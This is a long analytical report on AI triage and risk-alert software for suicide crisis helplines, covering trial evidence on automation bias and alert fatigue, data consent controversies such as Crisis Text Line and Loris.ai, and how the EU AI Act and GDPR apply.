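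The closest trial comes from ambulance dispatch. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in Sweden where at least two patients were waiting and only one ambulance was free. Nurses had already rated all the patients as low priority. In about half of the situations, chosen at random, the dispatcher saw which patient the software rated as most at risk. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided whom to help first.

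The researchers used vital signs, mostly taken by the ambulance crew, to judge who had been sickest. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, or one equally sick, in 68.3% of situations with the software and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have done so in 55.7%. The improvement only just reached statistical significance, and Spangler and colleagues warn that rerunning the random step they used to fill in missing data could put the result on either side of the significance threshold.

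Dispatchers followed the software 80.9% of the time. If they had always followed it, the sickest patient would have come first in 72.2% of situations. The difference from the actual rate implies that when dispatchers overruled the software, its choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, and a nurse may have heard something important that vital signs don't capture. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that overrides mostly correct errors.

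The screen also showed how confident the software was. Its choice was right in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%), so they were barely more likely to override it when it was more likely to be wrong. Their median decision time was 96 seconds with the software and 202 without it. Faster decisions get an ambulance moving sooner, but dispatchers may have saved some of that time by checking less.

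Staff on a text line would probably correct even fewer errors than the Swedish dispatchers did, because nobody has spoken to any of the people waiting. The dispatchers usually had two patients to compare, and a nurse had spoken to both.

### When software alerts a counsellor

Copenhagen's emergency medical service has tested software that alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests during calls. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) describe how the software analysed calls and updated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen in a randomly chosen half of the calls, and the system hid the alert in the rest.

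The alerts made little difference. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they couldn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. In 22 calls, the dispatcher didn't recognise the arrest despite a correct alert on the screen.

Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But only 17.8% of its alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own judgements that someone was in cardiac arrest. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics, who have some reason to trust their own judgement when about four out of five alerts are wrong. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for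 each extra arrest. Many people would accept that ratio for cardiac arrest, but few would accept 28 unwanted police visits for each extra person found to be at imminent risk.

The trial can't show whether dispatchers become less vigilant when the software raises no alert, because it included only cardiac arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers in Copenhagen also had little reason to be reassured when no alert appeared. The software might have detected nothing, an alert might have been withheld for the trial, or the server might have been down, as it was for about a quarter of calls. Counsellors on a crisis line with dependable alerts would have more reason to find the absence of an alert reassuring.

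Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published since 2021 for their review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, and found only two randomised trials, the Danish and Swedish ones. They judged one to have a high risk of bias and had some concerns about bias in the other.

### Too many alerts, or too much trust in them

People who get many alerts may stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. A helpline could make its alerts less intrusive, but then staff may ignore them altogether. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two alert designs in American neurology clinics, where software estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. A pop-up window led clinicians to decide to assess suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits (42%),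 compared with 12 of 307 (4%) for a small warning in the patient's record.

Even with the pop-up, clinicians documented an assessment in only 63 of the 121 visits where they had said they would do one. The trial also can't show that the alerts found anyone in danger. The average predicted risk was just over 3%, so if the scores were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within a month. The records showed no attempts or suicidal thoughts, though some may have gone unrecorded. A clinician who kept asking and finding nothing would probably start dismissing the pop-up.

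*Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues, 2022) reports on ten focus groups with a total of 40 hospital clinicians. Alert fatigue came up in seven of the groups, and more than half of the clinicians said they already received too many automated alerts. Most groups were interested in using suicide risk software, especially to find people whom ordinary screening misses. Every group wanted to see the reasons behind a score.

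Supervisors on a crisis line may suffer more from alert fatigue than counsellors do. On the invented line, a counsellor who took one 45-minute conversation at a time would see a flag in fewer than two out of three four-hour shifts. A supervisor watching 20 such counsellors would get about 12 flags per shift, ten of them false alarms.

Other experiments show people trusting software too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

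Two studies of pathologists report much lower figures than the mammogram studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave up a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in only 0.2% of observations. These percentages are shares of all assessments, including the many in which the software was right, so a very accurate tool would score low even if its users believed everything it told them. The mammogram figures cover only wrong suggestions, so the studies differ less than they seem to.

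None of these figures measures how often people overlook a problem because software failed to flag it, which is what matters for missed cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that it counted automation bias only when someone switched to a wrong answer the software had suggested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in aviation and monitoring tasks in which people overlooked problems that an older automated system had not flagged.

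Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, use the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to be reassured when software gives no alert. They argue that this trust grows as the software earns a good reputation, and that it leaves no trace because when a clinician misses a diagnosis after the software gave no alert, the record shows only the clinician's mistake. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

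A helpline could use practice conversations to test whether counsellors catch the software's errors. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with AI results that included eight deliberate false alarms and four deliberate misses. Trainers could plant the same kinds of error in role-plays and see how often counsellors failed to explore danger when no alert appeared.

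### The trial at the Dutch suicide helpline

113 Suicide Prevention, the national helpline in the Netherlands, ran a randomised trial of AI support for its chat counsellors. When a counsellor asked for help, the software searched 3,816 past chats that help-seekers had rated positively and showed five replies from similar moments. It did not assess risk. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues report in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* that the tool did not make counsellors feel better able to handle difficult situations. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated themselves 7.5 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial had 48 counsellors instead of the planned 74, so it could have missed a modest effect.

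According to the usage records, counsellors consulted the tool 152 times, excluding greetings and goodbyes, but only 64 of those were at a moment when it could help. The rest of the time, the counsellor had often already replied or the help-seeker was still typing. In the well-timed cases, the tool offered something usable 53 times, and counsellors copied or adapted a suggestion in 36 of them. They used none of the 11 sets of suggestions that the researchers judged unusable. This is a mildly encouraging sign that counsellors can reject bad advice, although the researchers knew what the counsellor had written when they judged the suggestions.

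Risk alerts would be harder to use well than the Dutch counsellors' tool, because an alert could appear while a counsellor was writing a delicate reply. The Dutch counsellors chose when to open their tool and still often got the timing wrong.

### When a supervisor must approve

A supervisor who must approve a call to emergency services can read the transcript, question the counsellor and refuse. This approval, which 988 recommends, protects people against some false alarms, but it can't catch missed cases because nobody brings them to the supervisor.

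The best evidence that staff and software can work well together comes from child protection, where staff decide whether a hotline report warrants sending an investigator to a family's home. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in which teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for some families but not for others. When teams had access to the score, children's later hospital visits for injuries fell by 29%, and the overall rate of investigation didn't change. Staff often chose not to investigate high-scoring children, and they correctly identified those who faced little future harm. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring staff to investigate every family above a certain score would probably not have helped.

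These overrides seem to have worked better than those of the Swedish dispatchers, probably in part because teams of about six, including a supervisor, discussed each report, usually the next weekday morning. The score also summarised the family's history, which left staff more time to consider the new allegation. A crisis line's software adds much less to what the counsellor already knows, because it analyses the same words.

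Staff can sometimes tell that a score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, examines a child maltreatment hotline where a technical glitch had produced incorrect scores. Grimon and Mills cite it as an example of experts partly making up for a software fault.

Scores can also lead supervisors to take stronger action. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors saw a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When they saw the score, supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for the other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, so the stronger action may have been justified. On a crisis line, a similar shift could lead to more police visits, and the benefit would depend on how many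 flags were right and what happened after the police arrived.

A supervisor may be more sceptical of software than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. But final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because AI raised more false alarms. If a counsellor accepts a flag and presents it as their own view, the supervisor may be less sceptical of it. The counsellor should tell the supervisor whether the software flagged the case first.

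### Volunteers

Volunteers may find it harder than the nurses in Copenhagen to disagree with software. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants, but by 9.6 points among students. The difference was sharper for false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when it had wrongly marked something. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. The aneurysm study had only nine readers, and interpreting a scan is a different skill from talking with someone in crisis, but both studies suggest that false alarms may sway new volunteers the most.

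Volunteers also get few chances to learn how the software fails. Suppose a volunteer on the invented line completes 200 hours, the commitment at Crisis Text Line, and takes one 45-minute conversation at a time. In about 267 conversations, they would see roughly 26 false alarms and five correct flags. There would be only about one missed case for every two volunteers, so most would never encounter one. They would come to expect that flags are usually wrong and to trust the software when it raises none. High turnover, which Salmi and colleagues describe as a problem in online suicide counselling, means that many leave before gaining even this much experience. Training would therefore have to include examples of missed cases.

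Fear of blame may stop a volunteer from overruling a flag. In Bentley and colleagues' study, legal liability was the most common concern and came up in all ten focus groups. Many clinicians worried about what would happen if they didn't hospitalise a patient the software had rated high-risk and the patient then died. Those clinicians were mostly doctors and psychologists, who face different legal risks from a volunteer. But volunteers would probably still dread a review after dismissing a correct flag, and might call a supervisor about every flag to avoid one. The supervisor would then have more false alarms to deal with.

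Another worry is that ranking will leave volunteers with a larger share of distressing conversations, which can happen when many people give up waiting. If everyone eventually gets an answer, ranking changes the order of conversations but not the mix. If the invented line could answer only half of its 10,000 contacts and took flagged people first, the share of conversations involving imminent risk would rise from 2% to about 3.8%.

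An AI system that handled the milder conversations would have a much larger effect. In the earlier example where AI answers first, people at serious risk made up 20% of all contacts but at least half of those passed to counsellors. Easier conversations may give volunteers some rest and help new volunteers build confidence. None of the trials described here measured distress or resignations among staff, so a helpline that adopted such a system would need to track both. It might also need shorter shifts or a way for volunteers to request an easier conversation.

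### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Asking every person about suicide is the best protection once a conversation has started, because it doesn't rely on the software noticing anything. It doesn't help people who are still waiting, and some people won't answer honestly. Bentley and colleagues cite research in which up to three-quarters of patients who later died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts at their last health visit. People who contact a suicide line may be more open than those patients.

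Staff may also stop asking questions too soon when a patient denies suicidal thoughts. At the hospital in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, nurses asked about methods, intent and plans only if the patient admitted to suicidal thoughts. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes clinics where a denial may end the assessment, though the clinician can continue. Software could help by prompting the counsellor to return to the subject later. Walsh and colleagues cite evidence that face-to-face screening and a statistical model together predict suicide risk better than either does alone.

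Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, used a model to find which counsellor messages were associated with better or worse results at the 113 helpline. Ending a chat early because the person was in an unsafe situation was associated with worse results. People in danger may do worse anyway, so this doesn't prove that ending the chat caused harm.

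Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which people relied less on AI advice, without losing accuracy, when they had to commit to their own answer first. They argue that this can't help when the software raises no alert, because nothing then prompts the check. It could help on a crisis line if counsellors had to record a judgement in every conversation before seeing whether the software had raised an alert. This would cause delay, so a line might make an exception when someone writes that an attempt is under way.

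Helplines can set the software to **never show "low risk"**. A green label encourages counsellors to relax, and removing it has almost no downside. But counsellors who know that the software flags danger may still take a blank screen to mean lower risk, and they would be partly right. On the invented line, 2% of all contacts are at imminent risk, compared with about 0.2% of those whom the loose setting leaves unflagged. Counsellors may treat 0.2% as zero and skip a question that takes seconds. No study described here compared a "low risk" label with a blank screen.

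The Copenhagen software shows that rescoring every second is technically possible while someone keeps talking. To rescore people waiting silently in a text queue, the helpline would have to message them to ask whether anything had changed. Rescoring also gives the software more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 10% of people each time and its errors were independent, it would flag 34% of them at least once in four attempts. The real increase would be smaller, because most of the text would be the same each time. Neither dispatch trial tested whether rescoring a queue finds people sooner.

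A maximum-wait rule moves anyone who has waited too long to the front, whatever their score. It limits the harm from a missed case without anyone having to detect the mistake, and its effect is known more from arithmetic than from experiments. It works only if the line has enough staff. In the earlier queue model with 20 busy counsellors, about one person in eight would wait more than 15 minutes if people were answered in order of arrival, so with a 15-minute limit the software's ranking would still set the order most of the time. With a single busy counsellor, roughly two-thirds would wait more than 30 minutes, so a 30-minute limit would mostly bring back order of arrival, and the line still couldn't meet the limit.

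**Auditing random unflagged conversations** is the most direct way to estimate how many people the software misses, but it needs a large sample. If reviewers read 500 unflagged conversations from the invented helpline, they would find about one missed person on average under the loose setting, and nearly a third of such audits would find nobody. Under the strict setting, they would find two or three on average. Even at the upper end of SAMHSA's requirement, monthly reviews would cover only 300 of 10,000 conversations, too few to tell the two settings apart reliably in one month. Reviewers could pool several months, or read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold and adjust the totals to account for this.

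An audit should also record whether the counsellor found the risk when the software missed it. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* makes a similar distinction for breast screening. The software would have ruled out 223 women who had cancer. Radiologists had also missed 82 of them, leaving 141 whom only the software would have missed. A helpline audit also has to include people who left the queue, who have no conversation to review and may include the missed cases that matter most.

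**Logging overrides.** Logging overrides is useful because without such records, researchers in the Swedish trial could not have learned that overrides tended to make the choice worse. A helpline would also need to log the flags that staff followed, or it would miss the cases where they followed a wrong one. None of the trials tested whether logging improves decisions, and it could do harm if staff fear that managers will use the log against them.

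Overruling the software should also take little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. Requiring a written reason for every override could therefore make counsellors follow more wrong flags. Letting them override a flag with one click during the conversation, and leave any explanation until afterwards, would avoid most of that problem.

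## Consent, confidentiality and the use of conversation data

A classifier has to learn to recognise people in danger from the messages of people who were in danger, often some of the most private they have ever sent. Those people were in a poor position to consent, because someone in crisis is unlikely to study a privacy policy and may feel they have nowhere else to turn. boyd, the founding board member who defended Crisis Text Line's ranking, wrote that terms of service are not consent and that nobody would read them.

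Crisis Text Line's privacy policy, updated in April 2026, still treats starting a conversation as agreement, and anyone who disagrees may not use the service. 988 asks texters to reply with a word to accept its terms. That is a clearer step, but a person who needs help will probably send the word without reading the terms.

How much this matters depends on what the helpline does with the messages. The sender may benefit if the helpline uses a message to decide how soon to reply. If it uses old conversations to train software, or passes them to researchers or a company, mostly other people benefit.

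### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

In 2016 Crisis Text Line invited academics to apply for access to its conversations and promised on its website that it would never share them for commercial use. *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (Reierson, 2024), by a former volunteer who campaigns for the line to change its data practices, describes what followed. By 29 July 2017 the promise had disappeared from the site. Nancy Lublin, who ran Crisis Text Line, also ran Loris.ai, a for-profit company incorporated that November. In January 2018 Loris.ai received a licence to use conversation transcripts with identifying details removed.

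According to boyd, the idea for a company to train businesses' staff grew out of the line's own training, which volunteers said also helped them at work. The board wanted income beyond donations but had refused to sell data outright. It let Lublin start the separate company, and the line kept a significant share in it. Some board members hoped the shares would eventually help fund the line. boyd hoped that if more people learned the skills taught in the training, fewer would need a crisis line.

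Loris later sold software that helps customer service staff respond to customers' moods. In 2021 it was still advertising that its AI drew on nearly 200 million messages from the crisis line, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line replied that the data was anonymous, the relationship was public and every texter received and consented to the terms. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Politico that the helpline might have legal consent but questioned whether it had "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent". The privacy group EPIC (2022) had supported giving academics data without identifying details, but said that commercial use of crisis conversations crossed an ethical line, however carefully the organisation had processed them.

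Three days after the report, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had stopped sharing data with Loris and had asked the company to delete the data it held. It said Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, and promised to make consent easier to understand. boyd, who had voted for the arrangement, wrote that it had been a mistake. Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the line's consent practices.

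Trujillo (2025), the line's chief executive, wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the line had cut all ties with Loris in 2022 and had never gained financially from sharing the data. These statements leave open whether Loris deleted the transcripts. Deleting them would not by itself remove what Loris's software had already learned.

In its defence, the line had also cited *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019). But the paper describes a pilot for academics, which barred projects that planned to make money from their results. An ethics committee vetted the proposals, and the line accepted 20 of more than 100. In Pisani, Gallo and colleagues' *Authors' Reply* (2025), ten of the paper's 13 authors said that nobody on the committee had known about Loris. The committee may have judged the research proposals well,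 but it had no chance to object to the Loris deal. The journal's *Correction* (2024) lists ties between the authors and the line that the paper had not declared.

Since 2023 an ethics board has also reviewed Crisis Text Line's in-house research. The line's *Your Digital Rights* promises to do "what's right—not just what's required". Yet the current privacy policy still allows the line to share anonymised data with third parties "for any reason", so it would not rule out another data-sharing deal like the one with Loris.

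### The dispute over Shout's research data

Shout's critics objected to the use of its conversations for academic research. Researchers at Imperial College London had access to more than 10.8 million messages from 271,445 conversations, some with texters as young as 13, according to The New Daily's *Royals’ mental health helpline exposed user conversations* (2022). The conversations took place between February 2018 and April 2020. The university had approved the study, and researchers could read the messages only on a secure server, after names, phone numbers and addresses had been removed.

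These are reasonable safeguards, but Shout had promised more. In March 2020 it stated on its website that "individual conversations cannot and will not ever be shared". By late 2021 it had removed that sentence. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was reportedly assessing whether the charity had mishandled data.

Shout (2022) replied that it shared only anonymous data and that researchers "cannot access complete conversations". The New Daily reported that the project received "full conversations". Both statements could be true if Shout no longer considered a conversation complete once names and places were removed, but few texters would have understood the original promise that way.

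A helpline that changes its policy for future texters still has to decide what it may do with conversations people had under an earlier promise. The safest course is to keep the promise that applied when the person texted. This may mean leaving older conversations out of a training set, even if they would make the software more accurate.

### Samaritans Radar

In 2014, Samaritans scanned the public posts of people who had not contacted it. Twitter users could sign up to Samaritans Radar, which searched posts by the accounts they followed for words suggesting distress. When it found some, it emailed the subscriber a link to the post and advice on offering support. It did not notify the person who wrote the post.

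Samaritans launched Radar, its Twitter-monitoring app, on 29 October 2014, suspended it nine days later and closed it permanently the following March. Many of the objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter to support one another and feared that users would censor themselves. A petition warned that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to find out when their targets were most vulnerable, according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. People could opt out by sending Samaritans a message, as ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reported, but only if they had heard of Radar.

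Samaritans argued that Radar raised no privacy issue because the posts it scanned were public. The regulator disagreed in a letter published on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs (*ICO*, 2015). It pointed out that an alert from Samaritans carries more weight than the original post, and that Radar had flagged people who were not in distress. Press reports suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine. The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and had probably broken data protection law.

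Most of these objections are weaker on a crisis line, where the person has asked for help and the score goes to trained staff rather than to an acquaintance who may be hostile. Self-censorship is still a concern, because people may write less openly if they know that software is scanning their messages.

### Why removing names is not enough

A crisis conversation can identify someone without naming them. Pisani and colleagues explain that very few details are enough to single out one person, and that combining datasets makes this easier because one dataset can fill the gaps in another.

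Suppose a texter in an area of 400,000 people mentions that she is 16, has a twin and has lost her father. Suppose also that 1 person in 80 there is 16, half of those are girls, 1 in 30 has a twin and 1 in 50 has lost their father. If these facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit is

400,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 × 1/30 × 1/50 ≈ 1.7

A classmate who read a helpline user's conversation could recognise her at once and would then learn everything else she had told the counsellor, while a stranger might need an obituary or a social media page to identify her.

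In the academic pilot, Crisis Text Line removed names and addresses and replaced revealing details, such as the name of a university, with vaguer ones. Each team received only the data it needed, on a remote computer that blocked copying and exporting. Contracts forbade researchers from trying to identify anyone, and boyd wrote that these controls existed because removing details might not be enough. The controls protected people only while the data stayed inside that system.

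Anonymising data also makes it harder for people to change their minds about sharing it. A texter can ask Crisis Text Line to delete a conversation by sending DELETE, but the line can't take back anonymised data it has already shared. Crisis Text Line and Shout both keep identifiable data for up to seven years and anonymised data indefinitely.

Training a generative model on conversations creates another risk, because such models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Shout has used anonymised conversations to build an AI texter that volunteers can practise with. A helpline that builds one should check whether it reproduces a real person's story.

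### Sending live messages to an outside company

A helpline can take months to remove identifying details and decide what to release before sharing data for research, but software that ranks a queue needs each message within seconds. An automatic filter can strip out many names and phone numbers first, but it will miss some, and it can't remove the person's story without removing the information the software uses to assess risk.

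If the software runs on another company's computers, that company receives the message. The contract must specify whether the company may keep a copy, let its employees read it or use it to train other products. Even with a good contract, the helpline depends on the company's security, and a court might order the company to hand over anything it has stored.

Texters may have little say in how their data is shared. Crisis Text Line's policy allows it to share even identifying information with contractors and service providers to run and improve the service. Shout, which gets its ranking technology from Crisis Text Line, told the BBC in 2022 that it sent the American organisation only anonymised data, under a strict agreement, and that none of it had gone to Loris.

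A helpline can avoid much of this by running the software itself. The Lebanese researchers transcribed calls on the helpline's own computers, and those in Beijing used a local model to produce anonymous summaries before sending anything to GPT-4. The Beijing approach suits reviews after a call better than live alerts. A small centre may not have the equipment and technical staff to run everything locally.

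988 Lifeline's rules for its centres are stricter about identifying information than Crisis Text Line's policy. 988 Lifeline says that nobody has to give their name, age or other identifying details to get help, and that centres will not share such details outside the Lifeline, even with funders, without consent. A centre that wants to bill someone's insurer must explain why it is asking for their details and record their consent. In an emergency, however, a supervisor may give the person's phone number to 911 without consent.

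These rules leave two gaps for AI. They don't specify whether a software company working for a centre counts as outside the Lifeline, and they don't cover conversations without identifying details. A centre could close both gaps by asking for consent before any conversation leaves its own systems, except when it needs to send emergency help.

### Ways of asking

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
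|---|---|---|
| Consent at the start | 988 texters send a word to accept the terms | People may accept anything in order to get help |
| Notice with an opt-out | Shout explains how it uses data and lets people object | People who don't read the notice can't object |
| Consent afterwards | Shout's optional survey after a conversation | Many people never reply |
| Notice for triage, separate consent for research | A possible combination of the others | Training the triage software also uses other people's words |

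Asking for consent afterwards is kinder, since the person is usually calmer and already has the help they came for. But it can leave out the people whose conversations would be most useful for training the software. Suppose that on the invented line with 10,000 contacts, 30% of people not at imminent risk later agree to share their conversations, but only 10% of the 200 at imminent risk do. The line would have 2,960 conversations, and only 20 would involve imminent risk. Software trained on so few of these examples would probably miss more people.

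Defenders of research without individual consent point to ethics boards, which can waive consent when data doesn't identify anyone. In *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, Eysenbach (2025) accepts this practice but notes that many companies have no such board. Eysenbach also describes a 2024 proposal that researchers using mental health data without permission should be open about it, let people withdraw their data and give them some influence over the research. Reierson warns that waiving consent can reduce people's trust in a service, and that research on children needs extra protection. Pisani and colleagues reply that ethics boards already consider vulnerable groups, though they agree that Crisis Text Line's terms could have been simpler.

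The fourth approach seems the best compromise. People who contact a crisis line can reasonably expect it to work out how urgent their situation is, so a short notice that software helps with this may be enough. Outside research has less to do with why they made contact, so the line should ask about it separately after the conversation. If too few people at high risk reply, an ethics board could decide whether the research is valuable enough to go ahead without their consent. Commercial use should always require explicit consent.

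Using conversations to train the line's own triage software is the hardest case. Current texters benefit from earlier texters' conversations, and theirs will help future texters in the same way, which is a good argument for allowing this use by default. The line should still tell texters plainly that it does this and let them remove their conversations before it uses them.

### Whether people can refuse a score

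Researchers have rarely asked helpline users what they think of risk scoring itself. Many respondents to the Australian survey that Neville cites were put off by automation, but the question didn't distinguish chatbots from software that orders a queue. Trans Lifeline's interviews show that some callers already fear being flagged, mainly because a flag might bring the police. A study in 12 European countries, cited by Eysenbach, found that people generally trusted commercial uses of health data less than research uses, but it didn't focus on helpline users. Researchers would learn more by asking whether people would accept a score that affected only their place in the queue.

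People currently have little chance to refuse automated triage. Crisis Text Line states in its policy that it may use it, and describes no way to opt out while still getting help. Texting STOP ends the conversation. Shout used to rely on consent for everything, but since November 2023 it has relied on other legal grounds to provide the service. It tells people that they can object to how it uses their data, but they have to do so in writing, and the software analyses their first message when it arrives. A new texter would therefore have to read the privacy notice and object before asking for help.

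A helpline could offer a simpler choice by letting people text a word to skip scoring, but it would then have to decide where to put them in the queue. Treating them as unflagged would punish them for refusing by making them wait the longest, while treating them as flagged would let anyone jump the queue by refusing.

One solution is to give people who refuse scoring a random place in the queue. In the earlier model with one busy counsellor, the loose setting flags 11.6% of contacts. If the line moved the same share of refusers to the front by lottery, refusers would wait about 90 minutes on average, the same as if the line answered everyone in order of arrival. But refusers at imminent risk would also wait 90 minutes on average, compared with 19 if they had let the software score them. The line would have to explain this longer wait in a sentence or two to someone who may be in no state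 to weigh it.

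## Law, standards and responsibility when the system fails

Lawmakers do not appear to have written any rule specifically for software that ranks a crisis line's queue, so a helpline has to work out which rules on emergency calls, medical devices, chatbots and health data apply to it. That can depend on things such as who runs the line or whether the software analyses callers' voices.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a charity's helpline

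The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these systems by use. Point 5(d), on emergencies, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending emergency services. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that it also covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give two examples that closely resemble helpline software. The first is a system that flags life-threatening calls waiting in a queue, which counts as high-risk even though a person decides how to respond to the flag. The second is a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to emergency mental health services.

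It is less clear whether a charity's helpline receives "emergency calls", which the Act does not define. The Commission suggests looking to telecoms law, where an emergency communication goes to an answering point run by a public authority or a private organisation recognised by the state. The centres that answer 112 fit this description, but most charities' helplines probably don't.

The patient triage wording could still apply, because the chatbot example refers only to "emergency mental health services" and doesn't mention state recognition. A helpline that mainly listens to callers could argue that it has no patients and isn't an emergency service, but that would be harder to argue for a suicide prevention line whose staff assess risk and call ambulances.

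A helpline that works for a public authority might also fall under point 5(a), on access to essential public services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page treats software that prioritises people for home care as high-risk. That example may not carry over to helplines, because people must qualify for home care but anyone can contact a helpline.

The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but never software that profiles people. Scoring someone's danger from their messages is probably profiling. Software that only transcribes emergency calls falls outside point 5(d). Adding a ranking function could change that, because one high-risk module can make the whole system high-risk, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out.

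A separate high-risk entry covers systems that recognise emotions from biometric data, which can include a voice, so software that infers despair from how a caller sounds might be high-risk on any helpline. That entry would not cover software that reads text messages.

The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts. Until a court decides, a suicide prevention charity would be wise to assume that its ranking software is high-risk.

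### What the Act requires, and when

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a European Union regulation of July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A charity could therefore avoid the duties by launching early and keeping its software's design largely unchanged, which could discourage it from making needed improvements.

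Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the developer and the organisation using the system.

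The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of an organisation that uses such a system. On a helpline, it would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the software, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents
- keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell help-seekers that it is using the software to make or assist decisions about them

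These duties would do little to correct a low score that nobody sees.

A helpline that builds its own software would also have the developer's duties, and one that adapts a general chatbot for triage might too. Under the July 2026 regulation, the original supplier normally has to help the new developer with documents and technical access, unless the supplier clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. In that case, a small charity could have all the developer's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

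Some duties already apply, whether or not the system is high-risk. Organisations must take measures to support AI literacy among staff and others who use AI on their behalf, which would include volunteers. An AI system that talks to people must also make clear that it is AI.

### Health data and automated decisions

A message about suicidal thoughts is health data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. A helpline needs a specific legal ground to use it, such as explicit consent, the provision of health or social care under a duty of secrecy, or a substantial public interest set out in law. Protecting someone's life is also a legal ground, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. This may apply to someone who is losing consciousness, but it would not apply to everyone in a queue.

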